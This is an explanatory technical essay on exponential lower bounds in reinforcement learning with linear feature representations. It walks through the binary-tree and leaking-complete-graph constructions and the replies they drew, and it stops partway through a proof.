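# Why good representations may not make reinforcement learning sample-efficient: exponential lower bounds and the structures that escape them

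## Features, values and what sample efficiency means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward and observes what happens next. Its goal is to find a rule of behaviour that earns a high total reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the episodic version, the process restarts after a fixed number of actions, called the horizon H.

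### A three-step example

For example, a robot moves through a building with five rooms. Every episode begins in the lobby and lasts three actions, so H = 3. In each room the robot can go left or right. The total reward of an episode never exceeds 1, a common convention in the theory.

| Step | Room | Action | Reward | Next room | Q* | Q of the coin-flip policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lobby | left | 0 | hall | 0.8 | 0.3 |
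| 1 | Lobby | right | 0.2 | yard | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Hall | left | 0 | dock | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Hall | right | 0 | dock or shed, half each | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Yard | left | 0 | dock 1 time in 4, else shed | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Yard | right | 0 | shed | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Dock | left | 0.8 | end | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Dock | right | 0 | end | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Shed | either | 0 | end | 0 | 0 |

A policy is a rule that picks an action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value in a state is the average total reward from following it from there to the end of the episode. Flipping a coin in every room has a value of 0.275 in the lobby. Always going left has a value of 0.8 there, and no policy does better.

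The Q-function of a policy π, written Q^π(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Q* is the Q-function of an optimal policy. If the whole table of rooms and rewards is known, one can compute Q* backwards from the last step:

Q*_h(s, a) = average of [ reward + max over a′ of Q*_{h+1}(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state. Going left in the yard, for instance, reaches the dock one time in four, and the dock is worth 0.8, so Q* is 0.2. A robot that looked only at the next reward would go right in the lobby, pocket 0.2 and forgo half of what it could have earned. A robot that has Q* needs nothing else, since it can take the action with the largest Q* in each room. The smallest difference between the best action and a worse one in the same state is the suboptimality gap, here 0.2 (in the yard).

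### Features and the hope behind them

With five rooms, the agent can keep one table entry for each room and action. If it sees through a camera instead, there are too many possible pictures for a table. Even a ten-by-ten grid of black and white pixels allows 2^100 pictures, about 10^30, and the agent will hardly ever see the same one twice. It needs a way to apply what it learned from one picture to another.

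*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) describes the common answer as having two parts, a feature map and a linear predictor. The feature map φ, also called a representation, turns a state s and an action a into a vector of d numbers. The linear predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which is written ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩, where θ is the list of weights. Engineers used to design the features by hand. Today a deep neural network, called the encoder, usually produces them, and it may have been trained beforehand on other data.

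The hope comes from supervised learning, where the learner receives examples with the right answers attached. A linear classifier on d features has only d weights to learn, however large the original images are, and a number of examples polynomial in d is enough to get close to the best such classifier, even if the best one still makes mistakes. If the same held for an agent, reducing each image to a hundred good features would leave only a hundred-dimensional problem. One reason Du and colleagues asked whether this holds for agents is that the deep Q-network, a well-known system that learned to play Atari games from pixels, needed millions of samples on some games.

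### Four meanings of a good representation

A representation can be "good" in quite different senses. Each condition below must hold at every step h, and the weights may change from step to step.

- Approximately linear Q*: some weights θ_h satisfy |Q*_h(s, a) − ⟨θ_h, φ(s, a)⟩| ≤ δ for every state and action, where δ is the approximation error.
- Exactly linear Q*: the same with δ = 0.
- All-policy linearity: for every policy π, and not just the optimal one, some weights θ_h^π satisfy Q^π_h(s, a) = ⟨θ_h^π, φ(s, a)⟩ for every state and action. An approximate version allows an error δ here too.
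- Linear optimal policy: some weights θ_h make an optimal action in every state the one with the largest ⟨θ_h, φ(s, a)⟩. The sum only has to rank the actions correctly and need not equal any value.

All-policy linearity implies linear Q*, because it covers every policy, including an optimal one. Linear Q* implies a linear optimal policy with the same weights. Approximately linear Q* implies a linear optimal policy only if the error δ is small enough. An error below half the suboptimality gap is sufficient, because the best action then still has the highest predicted value.

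The robot example shows that none of the implications holds in reverse. If the only feature is Q* itself, then d = 1 and Q* is linear with weight 1. But the coin-flip policy has Q-values of 0.3 and 0.25 in the lobby, where the feature is 0.8 and 0.4. No single weight maps 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.25, so all-policy linearity fails. Now suppose the feature is +1 for left and −1 for right. A weight of 1 picks left everywhere, which is optimal, so the optimal policy is linear. But Q* is far from linear in this feature. The predictions for left and right always have opposite signs, while the true values in the lobby are 0.8 and 0.4, so the smallest possible δ is 0.6.

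When the fit is exact, assumptions of this kind are called realizability, meaning that the class the learner searches contains the object to be learned. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, order the assumptions in the same way for any class, including neural networks. A class that contains Q* yields a class of policies that contains an optimal one, but the converse is not always true.

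### Counting samples

The sample complexity of a problem is the number of episodes (or queries, if the learner has a simulator) needed to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Such a guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the best possible number of episodes as order SAH³/ε² for an agent that keeps a separate entry for each state and action, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Because this number grows in proportion to S, an agent that can learn this way with five rooms as its states has no hope of doing so with 10^30 pictures.

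So the standard for learning with features is stricter. A method is sample-efficient if the number of samples it needs is polynomial in d, H and 1/ε and does not depend on the number of states. Many results also allow polynomial dependence on the number of actions. For H = 100, a polynomial such as H³ is a million, while the exponential 2^H is about 10^30.

Getting there requires some assumption. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) gives the classical worst case for a learner that has only a list of candidate policies. Ignoring factors that are powers of H, the learner needs about min(A^H, number of policies, SA)/ε² samples. The three terms correspond, in order, to three crude methods, which are playing random actions and reweighting the results, testing every policy in turn, and tabulating every state. Good features are proposed as a way to do better than all three.

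### What the agent may ask for

The sample count also depends on how the agent may interact with the environment. The weakest form of access is online interaction, where the agent can only play whole episodes from the start. For example, the robot must go left in the lobby before it can find out what going right does in the hall.

Being able to return to states already visited helps, and a programmer can make this possible by saving the state of a simulation and loading it again. After one visit to the hall, the robot can then try both actions there any number of times. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) describes this as easy to implement in most simulators, although most algorithms do not use it.

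A full simulator in the theoretical sense, also called a generative model, goes further by letting the learner query any action in any state, including the dock before the learner has found it. Yin, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, explain why this is hard to provide. To query a state of a robot arm among objects, the learner has to choose positions and velocities for all of them, and it will often choose combinations that are physically impossible, such as two objects in the same place. The strongest form of access is known transitions, where the learner knows the probability of each outcome of every action in every state and lacks only the rewards.

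Any method that works with weaker access to the environment also works with stronger access. With a simulator, H queries in a row make up an ordinary episode, so every online method also runs on a simulator. If no method with a simulator can succeed in fewer than N queries, then no online method can succeed in fewer than N/H episodes. An impossibility result is therefore more informative when it holds under stronger access, because it also covers the weaker kinds. Du and colleagues proved their lower bounds for known transitions, so the difficulty in their environments cannot come from having to learn those transitions. For algorithms, by contrast, a guarantee is most useful when it requires only online interaction.

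This distinction can determine whether learning is sample-efficient. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, found assumptions under which learning is sample-efficient with a simulator but takes exponentially many samples through online interaction. More access does not always help, though. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the problem can remain intractable for a learner given only a class of policies, even if it can return to visited states and the class contains an optimal policy.

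### How to read a lower bound

Most of the negative results in this field are minimax lower bounds. They limit how well even the best algorithm can do when each algorithm is evaluated on the environment in a fixed class that is worst for it. A lower bound of 2^H means that for every algorithm, the class contains at least one environment, which may differ between algorithms, on which the algorithm needs about 2^H trials. The problem is trivial for a single environment, because an algorithm can output the right policy without a single trial, as one that always outputs "always go left" does for the robot above.

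In the results about representations, the same features fit many MDPs in the class, in whichever of the four senses the theorem assumes. The learner has the features but does not know which of these MDPs it is in. An exponential lower bound therefore shows that features of this kind are not always enough. It does not show that a particular game with a particular encoder is hard, or that hard cases are common in practice. Van Roy and Dong (2019) made this point about the bounds for nearly correct features in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*. One can write down the features in those hard environments without knowing where the reward is, so it is no surprise that they do not help to find it.

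A lower bound is also a much stronger statement than the failure of one method. Foster and Rakhlin illustrate the difference with the "combination lock", a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other forfeits any chance of reward in that episode. An agent that picks actions at random reaches the reward with probability 2^−H, about one in a billion for H = 30. But the chain has only H + 2 states, and algorithms that deliberately seek out what they have tried least learn it in polynomial time, so the example shows only that random exploration fails.

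### Why fitting the data is not enough

The default method in supervised learning is empirical risk minimization, which chooses whichever predictor in the class makes the smallest error on the data. For a finite class and a bounded loss, its expected excess error after T examples is of order √(log(class size)/T), which does not depend on the number of possible inputs. For a million candidate predictors, the logarithm is about 14. Reinforcement learning has no such guarantee in general. Foster and Rakhlin present a class of two-action environments with S states and only S candidate models, one of them exactly right, in which the amount of data needed to learn grows with the smaller of S and 2^H instead of with log S.

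The reason is that the agent's own choices determine its data. Their simplest example has no states. One option always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A learner tries each once, then always chooses the one with the better average so far. With probability 1/4, the better option gives 0 on its first trial, and the learner never tries it again. The same rule would have worked if the learner had seen both rewards in every round, as a supervised learner in effect does.

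When a task has several steps, early actions also determine which states the agent sees later. A robot that always starts by going right can collect unlimited data about the yard but will get none about the hall. Its predictor can have a tiny error on that data and still be badly wrong in the places a better policy would visit. Du and colleagues call this problem distribution mismatch. The agent does not know which distribution of states its predictor needs to be accurate on.

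In a one-step problem, the reward is a noisy sample of Q*, so an agent with linear features could use it as a regression label. This no longer works over three steps, because the return also depends on later actions. A robot that goes left in the lobby and flips coins afterwards earns 0.3 on average, which is the Q-value of the coin-flip policy. To observe the 0.8 that Q* assigns to going left, it would already have to act optimally in the hall and at the dock.

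## Nearly correct features: one rewarded leaf in a binary tree

An agent has to act well before it can see what good actions are worth, and this is hardest when only one place in the environment gives a reward. Du and colleagues use such an environment, a binary tree with one rewarded leaf, for all their lower bounds. The tree is older, and Kakade, in *Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensional Systems*, traces it to work by Kearns, Mansour and Ng from 2000. Du and colleagues added features that are good by the definitions above but don't help the agent find the leaf.

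### Searching with a complete map

Suppose the robot's building has H levels of rooms. The robot starts in the single room on the top level, and each room above the bottom level has a left and a right door, which lead to separate rooms one level down. Paths never rejoin, so the bottom level has 2^(H−1) rooms, or 524,288 when H = 20. These rooms are the leaves of the tree. Entering one particular leaf earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The robot takes the last of its H actions inside a leaf, where it has no effect and also earns 0.

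Nothing in the building is random, and the robot has a complete map, so it can plan a route to any leaf. The only thing it doesn't know is where the reward is. An episode that ends in an empty leaf rules out only that leaf. The robot is in effect guessing a number from 1 to n and can only ask "is it i?".

Du and colleagues prove that a player who must be right with probability at least 0.9, whatever the number, needs at least 0.9n questions in the worst case. Suppose the number is random. Every answer is "no" until the player hits it, so a player who follows a fixed rule is working through a list it could have written in advance. If the list has fewer than 0.9n entries, more than a tenth of the numbers are missing from it, and the player has no basis for naming any of those. Choosing the list at random does not improve the player's average chance of success, and the chance on the worst number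 is no better than the average. For H = 20, the bound is about 472,000 episodes. A simulator would save the robot the walk to each leaf, but the robot would still have to check as many leaves.

### Vectors that are almost perpendicular

So far this is only the usual difficulty of an environment with 2^H − 1 states and no features. But Q* has a simple form. On each level, the door on the route to the reward has value 1, and every other door has value 0. To fit this pattern exactly for every possible location of the reward, a linear predictor needs as many dimensions as there are leaves. Du and colleagues noticed that allowing a small error reduces the number of dimensions to roughly the logarithm of the number of leaves.

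The reason is that in d dimensions, at most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but exponentially many can be almost perpendicular. The inner product of two independent random unit vectors depends only on the angle between them, so we can rotate both until the second lies along the first axis. The inner product is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is typically about 1/d, and the inner product is typically about 1/√d in size. Much larger values are very rare, since the probability that the inner product exceeds δ in size is at most exp(−dδ²/4) once dδ² is at least 6.

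The n vectors form fewer than n²/2 pairs. If d is at least 8 ln(n)/δ², the inner product of each pair exceeds δ in absolute value with probability at most 1/n², so with probability at least 1/2 no pair's does. This is a form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It implies that although the n × n identity matrix has rank n, some matrix of rank about 8 ln(n)/δ² agrees with it to within δ in every entry. Computer scientists call the smallest rank of any matrix that agrees this closely the approximate rank.

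Szepesvári's lecture notes *Limits of query-efficient planning* assign each door on a level its own vector from this set. Doors on different levels can share vectors, because the weights may change from step to step. (Du and colleagues keep a separate block of coordinates for each action, which roughly doubles the dimension.) The weights for a level are the vector of the door on the route to the reward. The prediction for that door is the vector's inner product with itself, which is 1, the true value. For any other door on the level, the prediction lies between −δ and δ, and the true value is 0. So Q* is linear in these features up to an error of δ.

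The same vectors work for every other policy. Doors off the route have value 0 under any policy. The door on the route has value p, the probability that the policy makes all the remaining correct turns, so the weights can be p times that door's vector. The features therefore satisfy the approximate version of all-policy linearity.

For an error of 0.25, the numbers are as follows.

| Levels H | Leaves n | Dimensions, 8 ln(n)/0.25² | Episodes needed, 0.9n |
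|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | about 800 | 461 |
| 20 | 524,288 | about 1,690 | about 472,000 |
| 30 | 5.4 × 10^8 | about 2,570 | 4.8 × 10^8 |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10^14 | about 4,350 | 5.1 × 10^14 |

With ten levels, the features are no more compact than a table with one entry per leaf. But each additional level doubles the number of leaves and adds only about 89 dimensions to the features.

A robot with the right weights would walk straight to the reward, since the error of 0.25 is below half the suboptimality gap, which is 1 here. But the right weights are the feature vector of the rewarded leaf, so searching for them means searching for that leaf. Suppose the robot has found 400,000 leaves empty. Weights that fit this experience must predict a value within 0.25 of zero at each of those leaves. The feature vectors of all 124,288 untried leaves do this, so the robot's experience rules out none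 of them.

### Where the threshold lies

The theorem of Du and colleagues for value-based learning puts these pieces together. For a family of such trees with two actions, any algorithm that finds a policy within 1/2 of the best with probability 0.9 needs a number of episodes of order

min{ |S|, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) },

where |S| is the number of states. The last term is roughly the number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit into d dimensions, with 16 in place of 8 because of the separate blocks for the two actions. If it is smaller than 2^H, the features cannot label the whole tree, and the proof uses a shorter tree instead. With A actions in each room, A^H replaces 2^H.

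The lower bound reaches the full 2^H when exp(dδ²/16) is at least 2^H, which requires δ to be at least about 3.3·√(H/d). For H = 50, an error of 0.24 is enough with 10,000 features, and 0.024 is enough with a million. Du and colleagues point out that the last layer of a modern neural network is often very wide, so the bound can apply even to a representation with a small error.

For the same error, the guarantee gets worse as the number of features grows. Van Roy and Dong explain that adding features makes a smaller error possible even when the features have nothing to do with the reward. An error of 0.24 with 50 features would be evidence that the features are related to the reward, but with 10,000 features it need not be.

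When the error is exactly zero, each empty leaf gives a linear equation that the weights must satisfy, and d independent equations determine the d unknowns. *Fundamental limits for linear function approximation* (Krishnamurthy, 2022) describes an algorithm that uses this when transitions and rewards are deterministic. For each step, it keeps a list of feature vectors with their exact Q* values. If a new action's vector is a linear combination of vectors on the list, the algorithm calculates the action's value from theirs. Otherwise it tries the action, finds the best value obtainable from the next state by the same procedure, and adds the result to the list. Each list has at most d entries, so the algorithm needs on the order of dH episodes. For H = 50 and d = 4,350, dH is about 220,000, compared with 5.1 × 10^14 for the tree with an error of 0.25.

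Du and colleagues call this gap between perfect and nearly perfect features an exponential separation. It depends on transitions being deterministic, because with random transitions even an exactly linear Q* does not guarantee efficient learning.

### Features that predict the transitions

Du and colleagues obtain the same lower bound for features that approximately describe how the environment works. In this model-based version of the result, the inner product of φ(s, a) with a second vector ψ(s′) must give the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a to within δ, and another linear function of φ(s, a) must give the expected reward to within δ. The tree meets these conditions too. If ψ(s′) is the vector of the door that leads to s′, the predicted probability is 1 for the room behind the chosen door and nearly 0 for every other room.

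This version is the least worrying of the three main results because its condition is weak: it limits the error for each next state separately, so the errors can add up. With half a million leaves and an error of up to 0.25 on each, the predicted probabilities behind a single door may be off by about 131,000 in total, although the true ones sum to 1. Du and colleagues acknowledge this. If the total error over all next states is small (a bound in total variation distance), polynomial algorithms exist that tolerate it. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) analyzes one such algorithm. It first proves that every policy's Q-function is then close to linear, and it enlarges the algorithm's exploration bonus by a term that grows with the error.

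### A perfect linear policy

The policy-based result shows that learning can take exponentially many samples even without the feature errors present in the results so far. The single feature from the first robot example, +1 for left and −1 for right, is enough to describe an optimal policy exactly, with one weight of +1 or −1 per level. This works because both doors of any room off the route are worth 0, so either choice is optimal there and only one room on each level matters. But there are 2^(H−1) ways to set the signs on the levels above the leaves, and each leads to a different leaf, so the robot still has to search for the rewarded one.

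In supervised classification, learning is easier with a margin, meaning that the correct answer beats every other answer by at least Δ when features and weights have length 1. Du and colleagues show that a margin does not help here either, but they need a more careful tree, in which every room has a single best action. The top room is worth 1/2. Going left preserves the value and going right lowers it by 1/(2H), so a robot that always goes left earns 1/2. Then they raise the reward of one leaf to 1. Going right is now the best action only in rooms on the route to that leaf, at most one per level.

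A linear policy for this tree must be able to single out any one room from all the others on its level. Exponentially many points can be placed on a sphere in d dimensions so that each can be separated from all the rest by a hyperplane, with some distance to spare. With these points as features, every tree in the family has an optimal linear policy with margin Δ, for any Δ below a certain constant, and the suboptimality gap is 1/(2·min{H, d}). Any algorithm that finds a policy within 1/4 of the best with probability 0.9 still needs on the order of min{2^H, 2^d} episodes.

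When H = 1, the same assumption describes an ordinary linear classifier, which is easy to learn. Kakade attributes the difference to data reuse. A supervised learner can test every candidate classifier on one training set. In the tree, an episode gives information only about the policies that would have ended in the same leaf, so the robot has to collect new data for nearly every candidate. The result also shows a gap between policies and values in deterministic environments, where a learner can learn exactly linear optimal values with O(dH) episodes but may need exponentially many to learn an exactly linear optimal policy.

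Copying an expert avoids the search. In the 20-level tree, one demonstration shows the robot all 19 turns that lead to the reward. More generally, if the expert's policy is linear in the features, the learner can treat the expert's states and actions as labelled examples and fit a classifier to them, a method called behaviour cloning. Du and colleagues cite earlier work by Ross and others showing that polynomially many samples are then enough. The demonstrations provide data from the states a good policy visits, which the robot could not collect by itself. The sample count for imitation excludes any samples the expert needed to find the leaf.

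### How accurate is accurate enough?

Two replies appeared in November 2019, and both reduced the result to a simpler problem. Because the robot knows the map, each leaf amounts to one action in a single-step problem, called a bandit. The question is then how many of n actions a learner must try to find one within ε of the best, given features that predict their rewards to within δ.

Van Roy and Dong show that when δ√d is at least √(8 ln n), some features reach the error δ without any information about the reward, so the learner has to try nearly every action. When δ√d is at most 1/100, a learner can find an action within 1/4 of the best in at most 3d·log(1 + 1/(dδ²)) trials. At each trial, it picks the action whose predicted reward varies most across the weights that still fit the data. Neither condition covers the wide range between these two thresholds.

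Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, relate the difficulty to the ratio between the accuracy the learner wants and the accuracy of the features. For suitable features and enough actions, the expected number of queries is at least

½ · exp( (d − 1)/8 · (δ/ε)² ).

If ε is a fixed multiple of δ, the bound is exponential in d. If ε is about δ√d, the bound is a constant. With d = 1,690, a learner needs at least about 260,000 queries to achieve ε = 4δ, about the same as for the tree. The bound falls to about 2,300 queries for ε = 5δ and about 4 for ε = 10δ.

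They also give a method that works for any features once ε is larger than 2δ(1 + √(2d)). It measures the rewards of a small core set of actions, at most 4d·log log d + 16 of them, and fits the weights by least squares. Each measured reward may differ from the best linear fit by up to δ, and the core set is chosen to limit how much these errors grow when extrapolated to other actions. The prediction for any other action combines the errors with coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most √(2d), so no prediction is off by more than δ(1 + √(2d)). For d = 1,690, the method needs about 13,500 queries and guarantees a result within about 118δ of the best. To get within 1/2 of the best, as in the theorem of Du and colleagues, the features would have to be accurate to about 0.004 instead of 0.25. The upper and lower bounds agree on the factor of √d, but their constants leave much of the range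 of errors between 0.004 and 0.25 unresolved.

Supervised learning has no such factor multiplying δ. With m random examples, the average squared error of a linear fit is of order d/m + δ². Lattimore and colleagues explain that the difference arises because a supervised learner is judged by its average error over the distribution its examples came from. An agent instead picks the action with the highest prediction, which may be far too high.

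Starting from the suboptimality gap leads to the same threshold. If the error is below half the gap, the right weights are enough to act well, but learning efficiently requires a much smaller error. In a bandit, *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) finds that efficient learning fails once the error exceeds roughly the gap divided by √d. For a gap of 1 and d = 1,690 features, the two limits are 0.5 and about 0.024. If the error falls between them, the right weights still give good actions, but efficient learning is impossible in the worst case.

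Lattimore and colleagues extend their method to problems with many steps, assuming approximate all-policy linearity and access to a simulator. The learner estimates the value of its current policy at a core set of state-action pairs by running the policy many times from each one. It fits the weights to these estimates, switches to the policy that picks the action with the highest fitted value in each state, and repeats. The horizon is infinite, and later rewards are discounted. With an effective horizon of H, the method finds a policy within order √d·H²·δ of the best, using order d·H⁴/δ² samples up to logarithmic factors.

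They believed that the factor H² could not be improved. Three years later, Weisz, György and colleagues (2022) reduced it to H in *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in 𝑞𝜋-realizable MDPs*. Their algorithm changes the action in a state only if the estimates are clear enough to guarantee an improvement, which stops errors from accumulating over successive policies. It also doesn't need a full simulator, only the ability to return to states it has already visited. They prove that any method with a substantially better guarantee than √d·H·δ needs exponentially many queries in the worst case, even with a full simulator.

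The replies are consistent with the theorem, and Du and colleagues cite them as showing that its dependence on d and δ is tight, but they changed how people read it. According to Szepesvári's notes, the first version of the paper concentrated on the case where the target accuracy is far better than δ√d, and this "made the outlook for designing robust RL methods quite bleak". Accuracy close to that of the features can require exponentially many samples. If a loss larger by a factor of √d and the horizon is acceptable, polynomially many samples are enough, provided that the learner has a simulator (or can return to visited states) and every policy's value function is nearly linear in the features.

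### Are almost all features hard?

Du and colleagues argue that their examples are not pathological. Random unit vectors work in the construction, so for the binary tree "almost all feature extractors induce a hard MDP instance", and they suggest that the problem may arise in practice. The "almost all" claim is right for random vectors. With 8 ln(n)/δ² dimensions, the proof only guarantees that the construction works with probability 1/2, but doubling the dimensions reduces the chance of failure to at most 1/(2n²).

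The inference from this result to practice is much weaker. "Almost all" refers to random assignments of vectors, and nobody chooses encoders that way. A random assignment makes any two doors in the building equally unrelated, while engineers train an encoder to give similar situations similar vectors. The claim also concerns a particular kind of reward. If the leaf rewards were exactly linear in the same random vectors, the robot could visit d suitable leaves and calculate the value of all the others. Du and colleagues say that additional assumptions, for example on the rewards, could be crucial.

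One can, in principle, check directly whether given features are hard. Lattimore and colleagues mention a trivial case in which every feature is zero, so all rewards lie within δ of zero and any action is close to optimal. For the general case, they define a number λ that depends on the features and on a budget of q queries. It is the largest value that a linear function of the features can reach on any other action while staying between −1 and 1 on q actions, where those q actions are chosen to make that value as small as possible. With q queries, a learner can estimate every reward to within slightly more than δ(1 + 2λ), and no learner can guarantee δ(1 + λ). This settles how well one can estimate all the rewards, but finding one good action might be easier, and Lattimore and colleagues have no matching lower bound for that.

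Another way to escape the lower bound is to restrict the weights. In the tree, the right weights are spread over all 1,690 coordinates. If at most k weights are nonzero, for a small fixed k, the number of candidates to distinguish is only polynomial in d. Lattimore and colleagues were "only modestly optimistic" that such sparsity would help. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) showed that it does in the one-step problem, with an algorithm that finds an action within order δ of the best in about (d/δ)^k queries.

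Over H steps the gain is smaller. Du, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, give an online algorithm that gets within order Hδ of the best policy, using polynomially many samples for fixed k. To show that no algorithm can do much better, they divide the binary tree's H levels into blocks of T levels and hide one reward of size δ in each block. A single fixed prediction is accurate enough wherever the rewards are placed, so it doesn't help locate them. Even with only one feature, any algorithm that gets within order (H/T)·δ of the best policy needs a number of samples exponential in T.

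## Exactly linear optimal values are not enough either

If Q* is exactly linear and neither transitions nor rewards involve chance, about dH episodes are enough to learn it. Du and colleagues listed the case of an exactly linear Q* in a random environment as an open question for all three kinds of access.

In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) constructed environments with exactly linear Q* in which every method with access to a simulator needs at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H)) queries, where Ω(d) means at least a constant times d. The method can query the simulator as often as it likes and only has to name a good action for one given state, which is easier than learning a whole policy.

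### A tree with exponentially many doors

In the binary tree, every door off the route was worth exactly 0, but the features predicted small nonzero values. Weisz and colleagues keep the almost perpendicular vectors but change the rewards so that the small predicted values become the true ones.

Every room in their tree has the same k doors, where k is exponential in d, and one door, a*, is the best in every room. Going through a* gives an immediate reward but leads to a dead end with no further rewards. A door that the robot has already used in the same episode also leads to a dead end, but gives no reward. Every other door leads to a new room one level down and gives no reward, except on the last level, where it gives a reward of 1 with a tiny probability.

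The reward for a* shrinks from level to level by a factor of about (1 − γ)/(2γ), where γ is the largest inner product between the vectors of two different doors. For γ = 1/5, the factor is 2. In the first room, the reward for a* is about 0.53, and every other door has a value between 0.13 and 0.27, equal to the reward for a* in the room behind it. The values roughly halve with each level. On level 20, the value of the best door exceeds that of any other by less than a millionth, and the other doors give a reward of 1 in fewer than one of every three million tries.

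For Q* to be linear, the value of a wrong door must match the reward for a* in the next room, and the features must not give away which door a* is. The feature vector of door a in room s at step h is

φ_h(s, a) = ( c_h, ((1 − γ)/(2γ))^(H−h+1) · σ(s, a) · v(a) ),

and the weights are a tiny constant times (1, v(a*)). Here v(a) is the vector of door a, and c_h and σ(s, a) are numbers that the learner knows. Weisz and colleagues compute σ for each door as if that door were a*. The values then match for whichever door really is a*, so the same features fit all k environments. The offset c_h keeps σ in a range where a* remains the best door.

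The robot can therefore learn about a* only by going through it or by seeing a payment on the last level. A simulator lets it jump to the last level, but it would have to query the rooms there millions of times to see one payment. With 3,000 features, the environment can have about 3.25 million doors. For H = 20, the constants in the proof then imply that any method that always gets within 0.07 of the best value needs at least 229,000 queries on average in the worst environment.

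All transitions in this tree are deterministic, and only the rewards on the last level are random. This randomness alone makes the method for deterministic environments fail, because the method needs exact values and a last-level query returns 0 or 1, not the tiny average reward.

### How errors grow from step to step

Weisz and colleagues also work out how many queries the most direct algorithm, least-squares value iteration, needs. The algorithm works backward from the last step, where Q* is the expected reward, to the first. At each step, it queries the simulator at a small core set of state-action pairs and fits the weights. It then uses the fitted values as estimates of the future when it fits the step before.

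Each fit can multiply the error inherited from the following step by as much as 2 + √(2d), which is about 79 for 3,000 features. By the first step, the original sampling error may have grown by this factor to the power H. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/δ² queries, up to logarithmic factors, to get within δ of the best value. (The paper's abstract omits the 2.) This number is a low-degree polynomial in d for two or three steps, but it exceeds 10^79 for 20 steps and 3,000 features.

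The upper and lower bounds are far apart, but they grow in a similar way. In its general form, the lower bound has a parameter η that one can choose within a certain range:

min{ exp((d − 1)^(2η)/8), 2^(−H) · d^(H(1/2 − η)) }.

With η = 1/4, the second term is d^(H/4)/2^H. If d is large enough to make this term the smaller one, both bounds are powers of d with an exponent proportional to H. In the worst case, therefore, errors unavoidably multiply to some extent from step to step.

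A constant suboptimality gap prevents this if the learner has a simulator. If the gap is at least Δ, a last-step fit with an error below Δ/2 identifies the best action in every state. At the step before, the learner can try an action, play optimally from then on, and use the total reward as a noisy but unbiased sample of Q*, so the fitting error doesn't carry over. Du and colleagues proved that the number of queries is polynomial in d, H and 1/Δ. In the tree of Weisz and colleagues, the gap on the last level is exponentially small, so 1/Δ and the query bound are exponentially large.

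This left the case of an agent with a constant gap but no simulator. Like the simulator-based learner, it would have to get the last step right first, but it can do so only in states it reaches.

### The leaking complete graph

Wang and colleagues proved that a constant gap is not enough to make online learning sample-efficient. In their environment, the "leaking complete graph", the agent is exponentially unlikely to reach the late steps, even though the rewards and gaps do not shrink with time.

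The construction starts with m unit vectors v(1), ..., v(m) in d dimensions, where any two have an inner product of at most γ = 1/6 in absolute value. Such a set exists with m = exp(γ²d/8) = exp(d/288), which is about 1.08 million for d = 4,000.

A building has m rooms. Every room has m doors, and door b leads to room b. A robot starts each episode in a random room. It can drop out of the building into a state f, where it stays until the episode ends. One door number, a*, is special, and each of its m possible values defines a different environment. The robot is not told which environment it is in.

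For two rooms a and b, define

p(a, b) = ⟨v(a), v(b)⟩ + 2γ = ⟨v(a), v(b)⟩ + 1/3.

If a and b are different, the inner product lies between −1/6 and 1/6, so p(a, b) lies between 1/6 and 1/2 and is a valid probability. The table describes the robot's choices in any room a other than a*, at any step before the last.

| Door | Next state | Reward | Features | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a* | f | p(a, a*) | (0, p(a, a*)·v(a*)) | p(a, a*), at least 1/6 |
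| a (the room's own number) | f | 1/8 | (1/8, 0) | 1/8 |
| any other b | room b with probability p(a, b), else f | −p(a, b)/3 | (0, p(a, b)·v(b)) | p(a, b)·⟨v(b), v(a*)⟩, at most 1/12 |

In room a*, door a* has the same number as the room and gives a reward of 1/8. In f, one action has reward 0 and features (0, 0), and every other action has reward −1 and features (−1, 0), so the optimal value of f is 0. At the last step, each action's reward is its Q* value from the table.

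The features do not depend on a*. The weights (1, v(a*)) give Q* exactly at every step, as one can check line by line. For example, the inner product for door a* is p(a, a*)⟨v(a*), v(a*)⟩, which equals p(a, a*) because v(a*) has unit length.

We still have to show that the last column of the table is Q*. At the last step this is true by definition. Suppose it is true at step h + 1. In any room b other than a*, door a* is worth at least 1/6, the room's own door is worth 1/8, and every other door is worth at most 1/2 · 1/6 = 1/12. The best choice is therefore a*, so room b is worth p(b, a*) = ⟨v(b), v(a*)⟩ + 1/3.

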